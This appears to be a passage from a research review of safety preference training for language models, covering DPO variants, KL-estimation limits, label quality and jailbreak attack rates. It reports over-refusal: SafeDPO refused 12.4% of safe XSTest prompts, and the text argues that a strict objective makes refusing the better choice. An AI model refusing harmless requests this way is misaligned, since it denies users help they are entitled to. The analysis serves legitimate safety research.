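A model trained on pairs of GPT-4o's answers and its own was much less safe than one trained only on its own answers. The training loss on the GPT-4o pairs fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial cues. They also found that attack rates were lowest when the classifier was moderately accurate, and suggest a "sweet spot" between a trivial distinction and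 one too faint to learn.

More accurate estimation would not fix this, because the KL measures the total difference between chosen and rejected responses, not only the difference in safety. Suppose that 90% of chosen and 10% of rejected responses are safe, that 99.9% of chosen and 0.1% of rejected responses have GPT-4o's style, and that the two features are independent within each set. The KL is then 8.7 nats, of which style contributes 6.9. An unsafe response in GPT-4o's style has a density ratio of 111, while a safe response in the model's own style has a ratio of 1/111. A policy that learned this ratio perfectly would strongly favor the unsafe response.

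However, the labels may be a simpler explanation for the drop in the table from about 55% to between 22% and 28%. In the three worst datasets, the source alone determined which response was chosen, and nobody compared the two for safety. The models had already learned from 50,000 safety examples, so many of the rejected responses may have been good refusals, in which case DPO would have made refusals less likely. Every dataset whose responses were compared for safety did much better, including the one whose responses all came from other sources. If the labels do explain the drop, the benefit of using the model's own responses is smaller.

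Attempts to identify a surface cue failed. For Llama-2-7B, pairs with a human-preferred response gave an attack rate of 51%. The rate was 49% when the two responses were matched for length, 60% when formatting artifacts were removed, and 53% when the responses were matched for relevance to the prompt. With 100 test prompts, the standard error is about five percentage points, so none of these is a clear change.

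The source of the responses made almost no difference to scores on five general benchmarks, though these experiments used prompts from a different dataset. Scores on such benchmarks often change little under preference training, so the benchmarks may not be sensitive enough to detect surface cues.

### The number of examples

N samples can certify a KL of at most ln N nats, which is 9.2 for 10,000 samples and 10.2 for 27,000. The KL between refusals and harmful answers could easily be larger. Certifying 20 nats, for example, would take about 18,000 times as many samples as SafeDPO had. Yet SafeDPO's responses were about 97% harmless, so what the models learned from these pairs didn't require a reliable estimate of the KL.

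Those counts don't account for what the models had learned beforehand. SafeDPO's reference model had already been fine-tuned with supervision on the same dataset, and pretraining had presumably taught all of these models to recognize harmful requests. These experiments therefore can't exclude the rival explanation for the predicted result, which is that the model had already learned how to refuse.

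Varying the amount of data would be more informative. Nian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method called DOG-DPO to select 11% of the preference pairs in a dataset. Training on this subset recovered most of the full dataset's safety gains across six safety benchmarks and two models.

This result is encouraging for anyone with a small dataset, but it is a weak test of the exponential requirement. If the achievable KL grows like ln N, nine times as much data adds only 2.2 nats, so the estimation limits would also predict a flat curve. Because the pairs were chosen carefully, the result also gives little indication of how a random 11% would perform. A stronger test would use random subsets over several orders of magnitude and a model with no earlier safety training.

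A dataset of ten thousand pairs may be large enough overall but contain very few pairs for some harm categories, and an average safety score can also hide such gaps. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying the same safety measure to every pair produces models that look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a minority of harm categories. The method sets a separate safety margin for each category and adjusts it during training.

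### Over-refusal and weak generalization

If a model ranks typical safety pairs correctly but gets the ratio wrong, the errors should appear on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest checks for this with 250 safe prompts, many of them worded to look dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. Kim and colleagues report these results:

| Training method | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts |
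|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO without unsafe chosen responses | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF (separate reward and cost models) | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, while DPO trained on harmlessness labels refused ten. The extra refusals could occur whether the ratio was extrapolated badly or perfectly. Suppose a model assigns probability q to an answer being unsafe, a helpful answer is worth 1 more than a refusal, and an unsafe answer is worth C less than a helpful one. Answering is then better than refusing only if q is below 1/C. At C = 30 the threshold is about 3%, and under SafeDPO's absolute ban on unsafe answers it is zero. Kim and colleagues likewise attribute the extra refusals to the strictness of the objective.

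The training data is another possible cause. If nearly all the prompts in a safety dataset are harmful, the model can lower its loss by refusing everything. The safe prompts in compliance–refusal data should counteract this, but the utility tests in the table of nine losses contain no borderline requests, so they can't show whether they do.

The opposite error is failing to refuse harmful prompts unlike those in training. In the 2025 experiments by Haldar and colleagues, one attack in 520 succeeded against KLDO on AdvBench, but half succeeded on SALAD. *Selective Generalization*, a forum post on fine-tuning models for new tasks without losing their alignment, describes a similar problem. Models overfitted to a limited set of alignment examples, and giving those examples enough weight to prevent misalignment reduced performance on the new task.

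Estimation error is again only one possible explanation. SALAD may contain kinds of request that the training data lacks, in which case adding more pairs like those already in it would not help. A model may also have learned to give a stock refusal to familiar wording.

Training several models on different random samples of the same safety data could separate these explanations. If the ratio is poorly estimated, the models should agree on typical prompts but differ in the size of their margins and in which borderline prompts they refuse. If the objective or a gap in the data is responsible, they should all make the same mistakes. The published results are mostly attack and refusal rates, which support the prediction that the ranking is easy to learn but don't test whether margins and borderline refusals differ between such models.
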